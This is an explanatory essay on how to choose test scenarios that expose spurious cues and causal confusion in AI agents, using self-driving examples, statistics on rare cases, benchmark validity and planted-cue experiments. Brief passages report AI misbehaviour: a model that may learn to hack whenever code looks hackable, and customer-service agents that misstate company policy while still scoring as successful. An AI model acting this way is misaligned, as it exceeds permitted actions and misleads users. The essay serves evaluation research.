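# Choosing test cases that reveal spurious correlations in AI agents

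## Spurious cues in agents and the problem of choosing tests

An AI system that learns from recorded behaviour can pick up the right action for the wrong reason. A standard example, mentioned in *Can Active Sampling Reduce Causal Confusion in Offline Reinforcement Learning?* (Gupta, Rudner and colleagues, 2023), is a self-driving agent that stops at pedestrian crossings whether or not a pedestrian is there, because crossings and pedestrians so often occur together. Suppose an examiner takes such a car past 200 crossings in a busy town centre, each with somebody on it or about to step onto it. The car stops at all 200, as a careful human would, so it gets full marks. The record of the drive would look the same if the software had been responding to the people.

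An empty crossing, or a person stepping into the road away from any crossing, could show whether the car responds to pedestrians or to a crossing's white stripes. A car that relies on the stripes stops at the empty crossing and may not stop for the person. Choosing test cases for spurious correlations means finding or building situations like these, usually for features much less obvious than white stripes.

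### Terms

An *agent* is a system that takes actions in sequence, and its *policy* is the rule it uses to turn observations into actions. A *scenario* is the setting in which the agent runs, such as a particular street with particular weather and other road users. A *trajectory* is the recorded sequence of observations and actions.

The *cause* is the feature that should determine the right action, here the pedestrian. A *spurious cue* is a feature that occurs with the right action in the training data but does not make it right, here the crossing. A *shortcut* is a decision rule that uses a spurious cue and works as long as the cue and the cause occur together. A policy shows *causal confusion* when it has learned to act on the cue instead of the cause. A *cue-breaking case* is a scenario in which the cue and the cause indicate different actions, such as the empty crossing.

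Whether a correlation is spurious depends on the intended task and cannot be determined from the data alone. Steinmann, Divo and colleagues (2024), in *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders*, formally define a spurious correlation as one between the target and a feature that is not relevant to solving the task as intended, so someone must first specify which features are relevant. In their example, a program sorts photographs into waterbirds and landbirds. The background is a spurious cue if the program should look at the bird, but a relevant feature if the user wants to sort by habitat. Bell and Wang (2024), in *The Pragmatic Frames of Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning*, reviewed 65 papers and found very few that relied on a formal causal definition. Researchers mostly objected to a correlation because it was irrelevant to the task, failed on new data, was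 not what a human would use, or did harm.

Many careful drivers slow down at an empty pedestrian crossing, so slowing down there is not evidence that an agent is confused. Stopping until a pedestrian appears would suggest confusion. An evaluator therefore has to decide which action is correct at an empty crossing before using the scenario to test for a spurious correlation.

Steinmann and colleagues also distinguish correlations that exist in the world from those that data collection introduces. The correlation between pedestrians and crossings exists in the world, because towns paint crossings where people walk. Collecting another million miles of driving data on the same streets will reproduce it in about the same proportion.

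### Where the names come from

Reliance on spurious cues is older than machine learning. The horse Clever Hans seemed to understand human language, but he was reading his questioners' faces and could not answer when he could not see them. Psychologists call this unintended cue learning. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) groups it with "dataset bias" and several related ideas under the term shortcut learning. The paper describes a small network trained to tell stars from moons in images where stars were always at the top right or bottom left and moons were in the other two corners. The network did well on new images with the same placement, but no better than guessing when placement no longer predicted the shape. Rules based on shape, location or the number of white pixels (the moons were smaller) all fitted the training images and the ordinary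 test images equally well, so adding more ordinary test images could not have shown which rule the network had learned.

The term "causal confusion" comes from imitation learning, in which a policy learns to reproduce an expert's recorded actions. In *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning*, de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine (2019) used it for policies that fail because they mistake what caused the expert to act. In *Feedback in Imitation Learning*, Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues (2021) trace reports of the problem back to 1989 and argue that "causal" is the wrong word. They point out that the learner in the experiments at issue could observe every variable, so plain imitation would have found the right policy given unlimited data covering every situation. They attribute the failures to covariate shift, in which the acting policy meets different states from those in the expert's recordings,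 combined with either limited data or a model too simple to represent the expert. They grant that the problem would be causal if a variable were hidden from the learner.

*Scalable Causal Imitation Learning* (2026) contains an example of that remaining kind. The task involves a single choice of route, so errors cannot build up, and the learner's states match the expert's. The copied rule still becomes wrong when an unobserved variable shifts at deployment. This problem is hard to see on familiar data, where two confounded policies scored 0.721 and 0.688 against the expert's 0.750, differences comparable to the noise in the evaluation.

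The dispute matters for training a policy because more varied data would fix one problem but not the other. It matters less for testing, because on either account the failure appears when the cue and the cause no longer occur together. Oh and Lee (2026), in *Teaching VLMs What to Say, Not How to Reason*, treat shortcut learning and causal confusion as one weakness of driving systems that map sensor input directly to driving decisions. Guo, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation*, call the whole family "a standing hazard of imitation learning". They add that each known instance has needed its own fix or burdensome repeated queries to an expert, and that nobody has shown that any of these fixes transfers to another instance.

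### What acting in sequence adds

An agent that brakes changes what its camera will show a second later, whereas an image classifier's answer has no effect on the next picture it gets. Agents can therefore be tested in two ways. *Open-loop testing* compares the agent's outputs with a recording. The software receives frames from a human's drive, proposes a path, and is scored on how close it stays to the path the human took. The next frame comes from the recording whatever the software proposes. *Closed-loop testing* lets the agent's actions change what happens next, on a road or in a simulator. The survey *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) explains that an open-loop score concerns the states an expert visited, and a closed-loop score the states the policy brings about itself. *CriticalScenes* (2026), a paper on generating dangerous driving scenes, points out that a path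 that looks reasonable beside the log may turn out differently when the planner has to replan repeatedly in a scene that reacts. *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning* (Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues, 2023) even characterises causally confused agents by their combination of low open-loop error and poor closed-loop performance. But closed-loop testing is not enough to expose a cue, since the drive through the town centre was a closed-loop test and the car passed it.

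Acting in sequence also creates cues that no photograph contains, because an agent's past actions become part of its inputs. A human driver who is braking now was almost always braking a moment ago, so a policy that just repeats the last action predicts recorded driving very well. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) is about this "copycat problem". In the related inertia problem, a policy that receives the car's speed learns that a stopped car stays stopped. Spencer and colleagues describe an example at a yellow light. The car brakes once by mistake, the braking enters its inputs, and it keeps braking. An evaluator who looks only at the street will not find that cue, because the agent's own output produces it.

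Errors can then build up. Suppose a policy picks the wrong action with probability ε at each of T steps. If each mistake affected only the step on which it happened, the expected number of wrong steps would be Tε. But a mistake can carry the agent into states that the expert never demonstrated, where further mistakes are more likely, and the worst-case bound that Spencer and colleagues restate is T²ε. With ε at 0.001 and T at 1,000, Tε is one wrong step, while T²ε is 1,000, the entire drive. Few real tasks are as bad as the bound, and Spencer and colleagues found that plain imitation did very well on the benchmarks then in common use. Still, a crash late in a run may result from the unfamiliar position the car was already in, and to connect the crash with a cue, someone has to find the step where the trajectory first went wrong.

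Conversely, an agent can reach the right result after making a wrong choice along the way. *Beyond Task Completion* (Cao, Driouich and Thomas, 2026) re-examined language-model agents on τ-bench, a set of customer-service tasks such as changing a flight booking. The benchmark had scored agents as successful when they completed the task. Between 27 and 78 per cent of those successes, depending on the model and the type of task, involved a violation along the way, such as misstating the company's policy. GPT-5 judged most of these violations and was also one of the three models tested, so the exact percentages deserve some caution. The study did not investigate why the agents broke the rules, and spurious cues may have had little to do with it. But it shows that a score for the end state can miss many errors along the way. Such a score would also miss a car's needless stops at empty crossings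 if the car arrived safely.

### Four decisions

Anyone who selects tests makes four decisions, sometimes without noticing.

The *pool* is the set of scenarios that tests can come from, such as a fleet's recordings, everything a simulator can generate, or a list an engineer wrote. If the pool contains no empty crossing, no selection method will find one.

The *rule for picking* test cases may be chance, an expert's judgement or a computed score. Gupta and colleagues already knew the cue in their simulated traffic, so they built scenarios with and without it and did not need to search.

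Testers also choose which behaviour to score. Collisions, distance from the human's path and arrival at the destination are common choices, but all of them can miss a needless stop. A model can evidently score well on such measures without camera input, since Oh and Lee note that driving models have achieved competitive results using only the car's own motion and navigation signals.

The *budget* is whatever runs out first, whether simulator hours, track days or people to label recordings. It makes the other decisions depend on one another, since a larger pool or a more laborious score leaves fewer runs.

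### Three aims that people mix up

Tests can be used to detect reliance on a spurious cue, to estimate how often the agent fails, or to find failures that would hurt somebody. One set of runs rarely works for all three, so the choice of test cases depends on the purpose.

Suppose the car makes ten runs on an empty road with a crossing and ten on the same road without one. It stops in all of the first ten and none of the others. The *cue effect* is the difference in how often an agent takes an action with the cue present and with it absent, all else being equal. Here it is as large as it can be, and twenty runs were enough to show that the car relies on the crossing. The car also made a mistake in half of the runs, but the evaluator should not report a failure rate of 50 per cent, because the scenarios were chosen for their contrast and not for their frequency. If one crossing in a thousand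 is empty in ordinary traffic, the car makes this mistake at one crossing in a thousand.

Estimating a failure rate requires scenarios chosen in the proportions in which they occur in the world, or a correction for choosing them differently. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2020) defines the failure rate as P_fail = E[1{f(x) ∉ ψ}], where x is a sequence of disturbances from the surroundings, f(x) is the resulting course of events, ψ is the safety rule, and the expectation weights each x by its likelihood. It distinguishes estimating this rate from *falsification*, which is the search for any x that makes the system break the rule, and from the search for the most likely such x.

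Both searches belong to the third aim, and both would ignore the ten needless stops if ψ only forbids collisions. *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals* (2024) also notes that falsification methods tend to converge on a single failure, such as the most likely or the most severe, and leave the others unexplored. Nor does finding a failure reveal its cause. If the car hits a pedestrian at night, far from any crossing, it may have been relying on crossing stripes as its cue to brake, or the camera may not have detected the person in the dark. Only further runs, with the lighting or the stripes changed, could distinguish those explanations.

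### Rare cases and unknown cues

Much of the difficulty is that revealing cases are rare. If one crossing in a thousand is empty, a random sample of 500 crossings has about a 60% chance of containing no empty ones. If the sample contains one, stopping there wrongly lowers the score by only 0.2 percentage points. Gupta and colleagues give this as a reason not to rely on average reward over ordinary episodes, because the average barely changes when the confusion is gone.

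Liu and Feng (2022), in *"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles*, note that at the safety level of human drivers, it takes on average about 100 million miles to observe a fatal accident. They also compare two estimates of how a policy should change during training, one computed from all the data and one that counts only the rare informative events. If those events make up a share ρ of the data, then under a simplifying assumption about independence, the estimate from all the data has at least 1/ρ times the variance of the other, or at least a million times for one event in a million. Liu and Feng study crashes and near misses, which differ from cases that break a spurious cue. An empty crossing can break a cue while endangering hardly anyone, and many crashes involve no misleading cue, so a collection of dangerous moments can still be a poor test for shortcuts.

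An engineer who suspects that the crossing is a spurious cue can overcome the rarity of empty crossings by generating thousands of them in a simulator. The harder problem is that often nobody suspects the cue. Geirhos and colleagues describe a program that detected pneumonia in X-ray scans from several hospitals but did surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. It had learned to recognise the hospital, for instance from a metal token on the scan, and combined that with how common pneumonia was there. Few people listing test cases for lung disease would have thought of the token. Gupta and colleagues observe that several remedies for causal confusion have the same limitation, because they give extra weight to examples that break the cue and so require somebody to know the cue beforehand.

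A spurious cue is especially hard to find when it is unknown and rarely occurs separately from the true cause in traffic, because random driving takes too long to expose it and testers don't know which cases to construct. If the cue and the cause often occurred separately, random driving would soon reveal even an unknown cue. If testers knew the cue, they could easily stage a case that separates it from the cause, even if such cases were rare in traffic.

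Some limits on what tests can prove follow from logic and arithmetic alone. The evidence on how to choose tests comes from studies with very different degrees of control. Researchers have the most control when they plant a cue themselves, and they then know what a good test should find. Others look for ways to pick the few informative trajectories out of a large recording. With game-playing, robotic and software agents, experimenters change the task after training and watch what the agent still pursues. In driving, they edit one detail of a scene and compare the two versions. Some methods use earlier results to choose each test, and others search for cues nobody had listed. Driving logs and road records offer the least control, because they capture the cues agents actually meet but no experimenter has held the rest of the scene constant.

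## What a set of tests can prove

### Which policies a test can separate

Suppose a self-driving car approaches a traffic light while another car does the same, slightly ahead in the next lane. The light is red or green, and the neighbouring car brakes or drives on. The neighbour's braking is no reason to stop, because it has its own lane, so only the light determines the right action. (With the other car directly in front, braking at a green light could be sensible.) In ordinary traffic the neighbour brakes at red and drives on at green, so nearly every recording shows one of those two combinations. Four rules fit such recordings perfectly:

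| Light | Neighbour | Light rule | Neighbour rule | Either-signal rule | Both-signals rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | Brakes | Brake | Brake | Brake | Brake |
| Red | Drives on | Brake | Drive | Brake | Drive |
| Green | Brakes | Drive | Brake | Brake | Drive |
| Green | Drives on | Drive | Drive | Drive | Drive |

Thousands more recordings of the top and bottom rows would not distinguish these rules. One run at a red light while the neighbour drives on distinguishes the light rule from the neighbour rule. But a car that brakes for either a red light or a braking neighbour also passes that run. It makes a mistake only when the light is green and the neighbour brakes. An evaluator who wants to show that the car follows the light alone needs to test both middle rows.

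*measuring spurious correlations with feature strength*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reports that when two features coincide in training, classifiers usually follow the stronger one. It also gives an example for software agents, in which a model that sees instructions to hack only during cybersecurity challenges may learn to hack whenever the code looks hackable. A test for this would use hackable code with no instruction to hack.

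Luo, Huang and colleagues (2026) prove the general condition in *Beyond Local Accuracy*. Given a list of candidate policies, a set of tests identifies a property exactly when every two candidates that differ in the property respond differently to at least one test. Otherwise, two candidates with different properties produce the same results, and any verdict based on those results is wrong about one of them, however many times the tests are repeated.

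They applied the condition to language models solving small logic problems. They wanted to know whether a model changes its answer when an edit to the problem changes the right answer, and keeps it when an edit does not. Seven candidate behaviours looked identical on the unedited problems. The full design had 36 types of observation, but two were enough to separate the ideal behaviour from the other six: one with an edit that changed the right answer and one with an edit that did not. These two serve the same purpose as the middle rows of the table. However, they are only known to be enough for the seven listed behaviours, since an unlisted one could pass both.

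Luo and colleagues also tested two real models, which answered 62 per cent of the unedited problems correctly but showed the full desired pattern only 32 per cent of the time. The second figure is lower partly because it requires correct answers to both the original and the edited problem.

Sometimes an evaluator has to decide whether to release an agent using only the uninformative rows. Behera and Payal (2026), in *Post-Audit Mirage*, derive a minimum error rate for this case. If a safe world and a harmful world produce the same test record, any decision procedure approves with the same probability p in both worlds, rejects with the same probability q, and abstains with the same probability r. The probability of error is p in the harmful world, where approval is wrong, and q in the safe world, where rejection is wrong. Since p + q = 1 − r, the larger of the two is at least (1 − r)/2. A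 procedure that abstains a fifth of the time is therefore wrong at least 40 per cent of the time in one of the worlds.

### The cue effect

Write A for the car's action, C for the light, and S for the neighbour, with S = 1 if it brakes and S = 0 if it does not. The cue effect when the light has the value c is

P(A = brake | do(S = 1), C = c) − P(A = brake | do(S = 0), C = c).

The notation do(S = 1) means that the tester makes the neighbour brake instead of waiting for it to brake on its own. At a red light, the cue effect is 1 − 1 = 0 for the light rule and 1 − 0 = 1 for the neighbour rule. For the either-signal rule, it is 0 at red and 1 at green, so the tester has to measure it at both. The average of the two could even be zero if a braking neighbour makes the car more likely to brake at green and less likely at red.

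A correlation found in driving logs has a similar formula, P(A = brake | S = 1) − P(A = brake | S = 0), but without the intervention it doesn't measure the cue effect. Suppose the logs hold 10,000 approaches. In 4,995 the light is red and the neighbour brakes, in another 4,995 it is green and the neighbour drives on, and each middle row of the table occurs five times. A car that obeys only the light brakes in 4,995 of the 5,000 approaches with a braking neighbour and in five of the other 5,000, a difference of 99.8 percentage points. For a car that copies its neighbour, the difference is 100 points. The two correlations are almost equal, although the cue effect is 0 for the first car and 1 for the second.

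Looking only at the red lights in the logs is of limited help, because it compares 4,995 approaches with five, and those five may be unusual in other ways. For example, the neighbour may have driven through the red light to make way for an ambulance whose siren also affected the tested car. Setting the cue deliberately and keeping everything else unchanged rules out such explanations.

### Worst-group error

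The middle rows barely affect the average error, so researchers often report the error in the worst group instead. *Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning* (Ye, Zheng and colleagues, 2024), a survey, defines a group by the right answer and the spurious feature together, so each row of the table is a group. The *worst-group error* is the maximum over all groups of e(g), the share of wrong actions in group g. The car that copies its neighbour makes ten mistakes in the 10,000 logged approaches, so its average error is 0.1 per cent, but its worst-group error is 100 per cent. The gap is smaller in real systems. One classifier that sorted waterbirds from landbirds had an average accuracy of 97.3 per cent, but its accuracy on waterbirds against land backgrounds was 72.6 per cent.

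*Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (2019) derives the same quantity as the largest expected loss that can result from changing the proportions of the groups. The loss is largest when every case comes from the worst group. A low worst-group error therefore limits the car's error in a town where neighbours often run red lights, provided the car behaves the same way within each group there.

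Measuring worst-group error requires somebody to label the cue, and the result is unreliable when groups are small. If a policy has a true failure rate of 10 per cent in each of 20 groups, and each group has five runs, the chance that at least one group shows two or more failures is about 82 per cent, in which case the evaluator would report a worst-group error of 40 per cent or more. A high error in one group may also be unrelated to the cue, for instance if red lights without a braking neighbour occur mostly at night, when the light is harder to detect on camera.

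### How many runs

If one approach in 1,000 breaks the cue, the probability that none of 1,000 random approaches breaks it is (1 − 0.001)^1000, or about 37 per cent. A 95 per cent chance of including at least one that does requires about 3,000 random approaches.

The same calculation limits what we can conclude from a set of runs with no failures. If the runs are independent and the true failure rate is p, the probability of n runs without a failure is (1 − p)^n. Setting this equal to 0.05 and taking logarithms gives n·ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p ≈ 3/n. If the failure rate were higher than 3/n, n runs would all succeed less than 5 per cent of the time, so statisticians treat 3/n as an upper bound with 95 per cent confidence.

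The car passed 200 crossings in the town centre without a mistake, which puts an upper bound of 1.5 per cent on its mistake rate. It could still be relying entirely on the white stripes, because that would cause a mistake at only 0.1 per cent of crossings if one in 1,000 is empty.

If an agent fails at a rate of ε, random testing takes 1/ε runs on average to find the first failure. Showing that the rate is below ε takes about 3/ε runs without a failure. For the human rate of roughly one fatal accident per 100 million miles, that is about 300 million miles without a death. This bound on the failure rate applies only to the conditions from which the runs came. It also assumes that the runs are independent, and a thousand repetitions of the same simulated street may amount to little more than one independent run.

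Importance sampling, which draws rare cases more often and corrects for this afterwards, can reduce the number of tests needed. When the cue is known, staging the case reduces it most. Sixty staged runs at empty crossings without a needless stop put an upper bound of 5 per cent on the stopping rate there. A car driving at random would have to pass about 60,000 crossings to find 60 empty ones.

Real agents rarely have cue effects of exactly 0 or 1. Suppose a car brakes at green lights in 5 per cent of runs when the neighbour drives on and in 25 per cent when the neighbour brakes. The tester runs n pairs of scenarios that differ only in the neighbour. For a 5 per cent risk of a false alarm and an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference, the usual approximation is

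n ≈ (1.96 + 0.84)² × V / d²,

where d is the difference in rates, here 0.20, and V is the variance of the difference within one pair. If chance affects the two runs of a pair independently, V = 0.05 × 0.95 + 0.25 × 0.75 = 0.235, and n is about 47 pairs. If the runs share their random events, so that a car which brakes without the cue always brakes with it too, V falls to 0.20 − 0.20² = 0.16 and 32 pairs suffice. (Exact tests for small samples need somewhat more.) Smaller effects are much more expensive. Separating 5 per cent from 7 per cent takes about 2,200 pairs when the runs are independent.

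When testers cannot stage a case and must wait for it to occur, small effects in rare groups are especially hard to detect. Behera and Payal simulated a monitor that uses new outcomes after an agent's release to test whether a group's rate of harm is above or below 15 per cent. They varied the rate's distance from that threshold between 2.5 and 10 percentage points, the group's share of cases between 2 and 50 per cent, and whether the monitor received all outcomes or half of them. Only four of the 18 settings allowed a reliable decision within 20,000 observations. A test at one fixed sample size would need fewer observations, because their monitor allows for a check after every one.

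### Many cues at once

A street scene contains many possible cues, such as the neighbour's brake lights, rain, a parked van and the colour of the road surface. Ten cues that can each be present or absent give 2^10 = 1,024 combinations. Testing each combination 47 times takes about 48,000 runs. Twenty cues give more than a million combinations.

Changing one factor at a time takes far fewer scenarios. The tester runs a baseline scenario and then ten more, each with a single cue switched on, for 11 in all. This finds any cue that affects the agent by itself in the baseline. It misses a cue that has an effect only in combination with another, such as brake lights that mislead the car only in the rain when the baseline is dry. The baseline matters even for a single cue. If a car brakes for either a red light or its neighbour, the tests will show no effect of the neighbour when every scenario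 has a red light.

*Pairwise coverage* means that for any two cues, all four combinations of present and absent occur somewhere in the set. Six scenarios are enough for ten cues. One scenario has every cue off. Each cue is on in three of the other five, with a different three for each cue, and there are ten ways to choose three scenarios from five. Any two such choices overlap, so each pair of cues appears together at least once. Because the choices differ, each cue also appears at least once without the other. A similar construction with seven scenarios handles up to 15 factors, so the traffic light can be one of them. Every cue then occurs, both on and off, with both red and green.

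Pairwise coverage is good at detecting failures that need at most two factors together, provided nothing else in the scenario masks them, but it can miss a failure that needs three. It is poor at identifying which cue caused a failure, because several cues are on in each of the other scenarios.

If exactly one cue causes an agent to fail, a tester can find it quickly by repeatedly halving the set of candidates. Suppose the agent fails with 64 cues present and succeeds with none. The tester switches on 32 of them. If the agent fails, the responsible cue is among those 32, and otherwise it is among the rest. Five more tests narrow the candidates to one, so six tests are enough. No method can guarantee finding the cue in fewer, because five yes-or-no results distinguish at most 32 possibilities. Testing cues one at a time could take 63 tests.

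The method breaks down in several common situations:

- *Noise.* If each test gives the wrong answer 10 per cent of the time, all six are right with a probability of only 53 per cent. Running each test five times and taking the majority raises that to about 95 per cent, at a cost of 30 runs. An agent whose braking rate merely rises from 5 to 25 per cent needs dozens of runs at every step.
- *Interacting cues.* If the failure requires brake lights and rain together, a random split puts them in different halves about half the time. Neither half then triggers the failure, and both look innocent.
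- *Cues that cancel out.* If one cue makes the car brake and another makes it drive on, the scenario with all 64 present may look normal. The tester has no failure to trace and never starts the search. Changing one factor at a time would find the first cue in a baseline where the car drives on, but the second only in a baseline where it brakes.

All these designs also assume that the tester can switch each cue on and off independently, which is easier in a simulator than on a road.

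### Enough tests to imply a causal model

*Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) proves that, for almost all decision tasks of a certain type, an agent with zero *regret* under every change in a large class must have learned the true causal model of everything that affects its utility. Regret is the shortfall in expected utility compared with the best possible policy. A causal model is a graph of which variables influence which, together with the probabilities that govern each influence. If the regret is small but not zero, the learned model is approximate, and the bound on its errors grows in proportion to the regret. Conversely, an agent with an accurate causal model has what it needs to find low-regret policies.

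"Learned" here means that somebody who knew the agent's utility function and could see its policy under all the changes could reconstruct the causal model. The proof does this by finding the points at which the agent switches from one decision to another. Suppose a tester fixes every relevant variable in one situation so that driving on beats braking by 10 units of utility. In another situation the tester fixes only one variable, and braking is better by an unknown amount x. The agent knows that the second situation occurs with probability q, but not which situation it is in. An optimal agent switches from driving on to braking when qx = 10(1 − q). If it switches at q = 0.2, then x must be 40. Because the tester knows the utilities, they can use x to work out the probabilities of the variables they left free.

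The theorem requires low regret under all mixtures of *local interventions* on all the environment's variables, including ones the agent cannot observe. A local intervention changes a variable without regard to the others, such as by fixing its value or shifting it. A yes-or-no variable allows four such operations: leave it alone, reverse it, fix it at yes or fix it at no. Ten such variables give 4^10 combinations, slightly more than a million, and the tester can mix these in any proportions. No finite benchmark can cover nearly all of these mixtures, so a good score on one does not show that the agent has a causal model. Richens and Everitt expect agents that are robust to fewer changes to reveal some causal knowledge, but less than the full model.

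The proof also covers only decisions that do not change the conditions they depend on to succeed. Classifying a photograph qualifies, but driving does not, because braking changes the traffic around the car. Richens and Everitt think the result can be extended. A related paper, *General agents contain world models* (2025), shows that what an agent must learn depends on how far ahead it plans. An agent that considers only the immediate outcome can be optimal without having learned how its actions change the world. So a self-driving car could score perfectly on isolated braking decisions without having learned how its braking affects traffic.

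The contrapositive of the theorem is the most useful form for choosing tests. If an agent has not learned a good approximation of the causal model, then in almost every task covered by the proof, its regret is high under some combination of interventions. A test that would reveal the problem therefore exists, but the theorem does not show how to find it among the million combinations and their mixtures.

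### Benchmarks that cannot detect the problem

Most published robustness benchmarks test only a few changes between training and test data. Researchers train a model on data from some sources and test it on data from another, such as a new hospital. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) compared methods designed for unfamiliar data on seven datasets and found that careful ordinary training matched the best of them. Models with higher accuracy on familiar data also tend to have higher accuracy on the new data, a pattern called *accuracy on the line*. These results might suggest that spurious cues do little harm.

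Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025), in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, argue instead that relying on such cues does not lower a model's score on the test data in most of these benchmarks. They derive necessary and sufficient conditions for a change in the data to reveal that reliance. The central condition, stated more simply in an earlier workshop paper, *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning*, is that the spurious correlation in the test data must reverse or become sufficiently weak relative to the noise.

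A test that only slightly weakens a spurious correlation can still reward a model for relying on it. Suppose a car's camera reads traffic lights correctly 80 per cent of the time, while the neighbouring car does what the light requires 90 per cent of the time. A model that copies the neighbouring car then scores 90 per cent, and one that follows the camera scores 80. In a new town where neighbouring cars are right 85 per cent of the time, copying still scores higher, so a benchmark built from that town would also reward the shortcut. Following the camera scores higher only where neighbouring cars are right less than 80 per cent of the time. If they are right 10 per cent of the time, copying scores 10 per cent and following the camera still scores 80.

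ColoredMNIST, a set of handwritten digits whose colour is correlated with the label, contains a reversal of this kind. *Target Conditioned Representation Independence (TCRI); From Domain-Invariant to Domain-General Representations* (2022) reports that standard methods kept high accuracy in the two parts of the data where colour and label had the usual relationship, but did poorly in the part where it was reversed. Adding a part with a somewhat weaker correlation in the usual direction left a large gap between the worst and the median accuracy, while adding one with a reversed correlation made the gap much smaller.

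Salaudeen and colleagues prove that accuracy on the line disappears when their conditions hold, so evaluators can check a dataset by looking for this pattern. The researchers found it in most of the leading datasets they checked, which are therefore probably unsuitable for testing robustness to spurious cues. Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025) describes a case such benchmarks would miss. A model for detecting collapsed lungs had learned to rely on chest tubes, which doctors insert after the diagnosis. A useful test set would include patients with a collapsed lung and no tube yet. Salaudeen and colleagues suggest looking for natural interventions, which are unplanned events, such as a pandemic, that change a correlation.

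Even a benchmark that shows accuracy on the line overall may contain useful cases. In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) searched widely used test sets for subsets on which models with higher accuracy on familiar data did worse. Some of these subsets made up more than half of the test set. According to Jarvis, in *Why it’s critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics*, the researchers used thousands of models and set aside the examples that models got wrong most often, to avoid mistaking difficulty for the effect of spurious cues. In one case, chest X-ray models that were better at diagnosis overall did worse on patients with an enlarged heart. A search through many examples will turn up some on which good models fail by chance, so a subset is convincing only if the pattern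 also holds for models that weren't used to select it.

The absence of accuracy on the line is weaker evidence than its presence. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2025) shows that noisy data combined with irrelevant features can also produce large errors on new data, and that larger datasets do not fix this and may make it worse. A benchmark that lacks accuracy on the line may therefore be measuring the effects of bad labels as well as spurious cues.

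Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun (2024), in *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks*, judged benchmarks by different criteria and also found serious problems. They required that ordinary training do clearly worse on some groups than on others, that different methods get different scores, and that the benchmark rank methods much as similar benchmarks do. ImageNetBG, which tests whether image classifiers rely on backgrounds, met none of these requirements. An ordinarily trained model's accuracy varied across ImageNetBG's groups with a standard deviation of only 0.65 percentage points, compared with 12.65 on Waterbirds, which shows birds on land and water backgrounds. Rankings could also differ greatly between benchmarks, and the best method on Waterbirds was the second-worst on NICO++, another image benchmark. Instead of averaging such results, Bell and colleagues recommend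 estimating how much the spurious correlation adds to the difficulty of one's own task and relying on the benchmark where it adds a similar amount.

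## Experiments with planted cues

An evaluator testing an ordinary self-driving car doesn't know in advance which spurious cues it relies on, if any, so clean results may mean that it relies on none or that the tests used the wrong scenarios. Researchers can remove much of this doubt by planting a cue themselves. They build the training data so that a feature they choose accompanies the right action, train an agent on that data, and then include tests where the cue appears without the real cause of the action and where the cause appears without the cue. In a simulator, for example, they could have the neighbouring car brake at every red light and at no green one during training, then test the agent at a green light beside a braking neighbour.

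An agent may not use a cue planted in its training data. The same feature can also affect an agent that never trained on the planted correlation. The better experiments therefore train a second agent on data without the correlation and give both agents the same tests.

### The previous action as an input

De Haan and colleagues planted the expert's previous action in the policy's input. They illustrate the problem with a driver who brakes for a pedestrian, which turns on a light on the dashboard. A policy that sees the dashboard in the recordings can learn to brake only when the light is on. It would then never start braking on the road, because the light stays off until the car brakes. A policy trained on the same recordings with the dashboard masked has to rely on the pedestrian instead.

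The experiments used a car that must climb a hill (MountainCar), a simulated hopping robot (Hopper) and three Atari games. One version of each task added the previous action to the input, either as an extra number in the list of measurements or as a digit printed on the game screen. In the comparison version, random noise replaced the number, or the screen had no digit. The policies trained on the two versions had the same network and learned from the same demonstrations, and both predicted held-out expert actions almost perfectly. But the policy with the extra information needed many more demonstrations to perform as well, or never did. In Pong, it had lower prediction error on recordings but scored lower in play, so an open-loop test would have ranked the worse policy higher.

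More analysis of the recordings would not have helped. In MountainCar, the two true causes carried 0.38 and 0.71 bits of information about the expert's action and the planted cue carried 0.65, so strength of association could not distinguish the cue from the causes. A standard causal discovery method measures how much information each input adds once the previous step is known. By that measure, all three inputs fell below 0.03 bits, which would suggest that none of them was a cause. The method fails here because the previous step already determines the present inputs.

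De Haan and colleagues therefore turned to experiments. With n inputs, each of which may or may not be a cause, there are 2^n candidate causal graphs. They trained a single network to act as a policy for every graph:

π_G(X) = f(X ⊙ G, G).

Here X is the list of inputs, G is a list of ones and zeros, and ⊙ multiplies them entry by entry, so the network receives only the inputs marked with a one. G changed at random during training. Afterwards, the researchers could switch any set of inputs on or off and watch how the policy behaved.

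The first of two methods for choosing among the graphs used test runs. The program draws a graph, runs that graph's policy for one episode, records the total reward, and fits a linear model that weights each input by how well policies that use it have done. It then favours graphs with highly weighted inputs in the next draw. This method found the true causes in MountainCar and in Hopper, even though Hopper has 14 inputs and so 16,384 graphs. In both, it approached the performance of the policy without the planted cue after tens of episodes. An alternative method that makes the agent's trajectories resemble the expert's needed about 1,500 episodes on Hopper. The first method needs fewer episodes because it estimates one weight per input instead of one score per graph, but it can misjudge inputs that matter only in combination.

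The second way was to ask the expert. The program collects states, computes how much the policies for different graphs disagree in each, and asks the expert what to do where they disagree most. This steers the questions towards cue-breaking cases without anyone naming the cue. On MountainCar and Hopper, it beat DAgger, a well-known method that asks an expert to label states the learner reaches. DAgger needed hundreds of queries on MountainCar and tens of thousands on Hopper to do as well. The expert queries did not work on the Atari games. De Haan and colleagues think this is because agreement with an expert is an imperfect stand-in for the game score.

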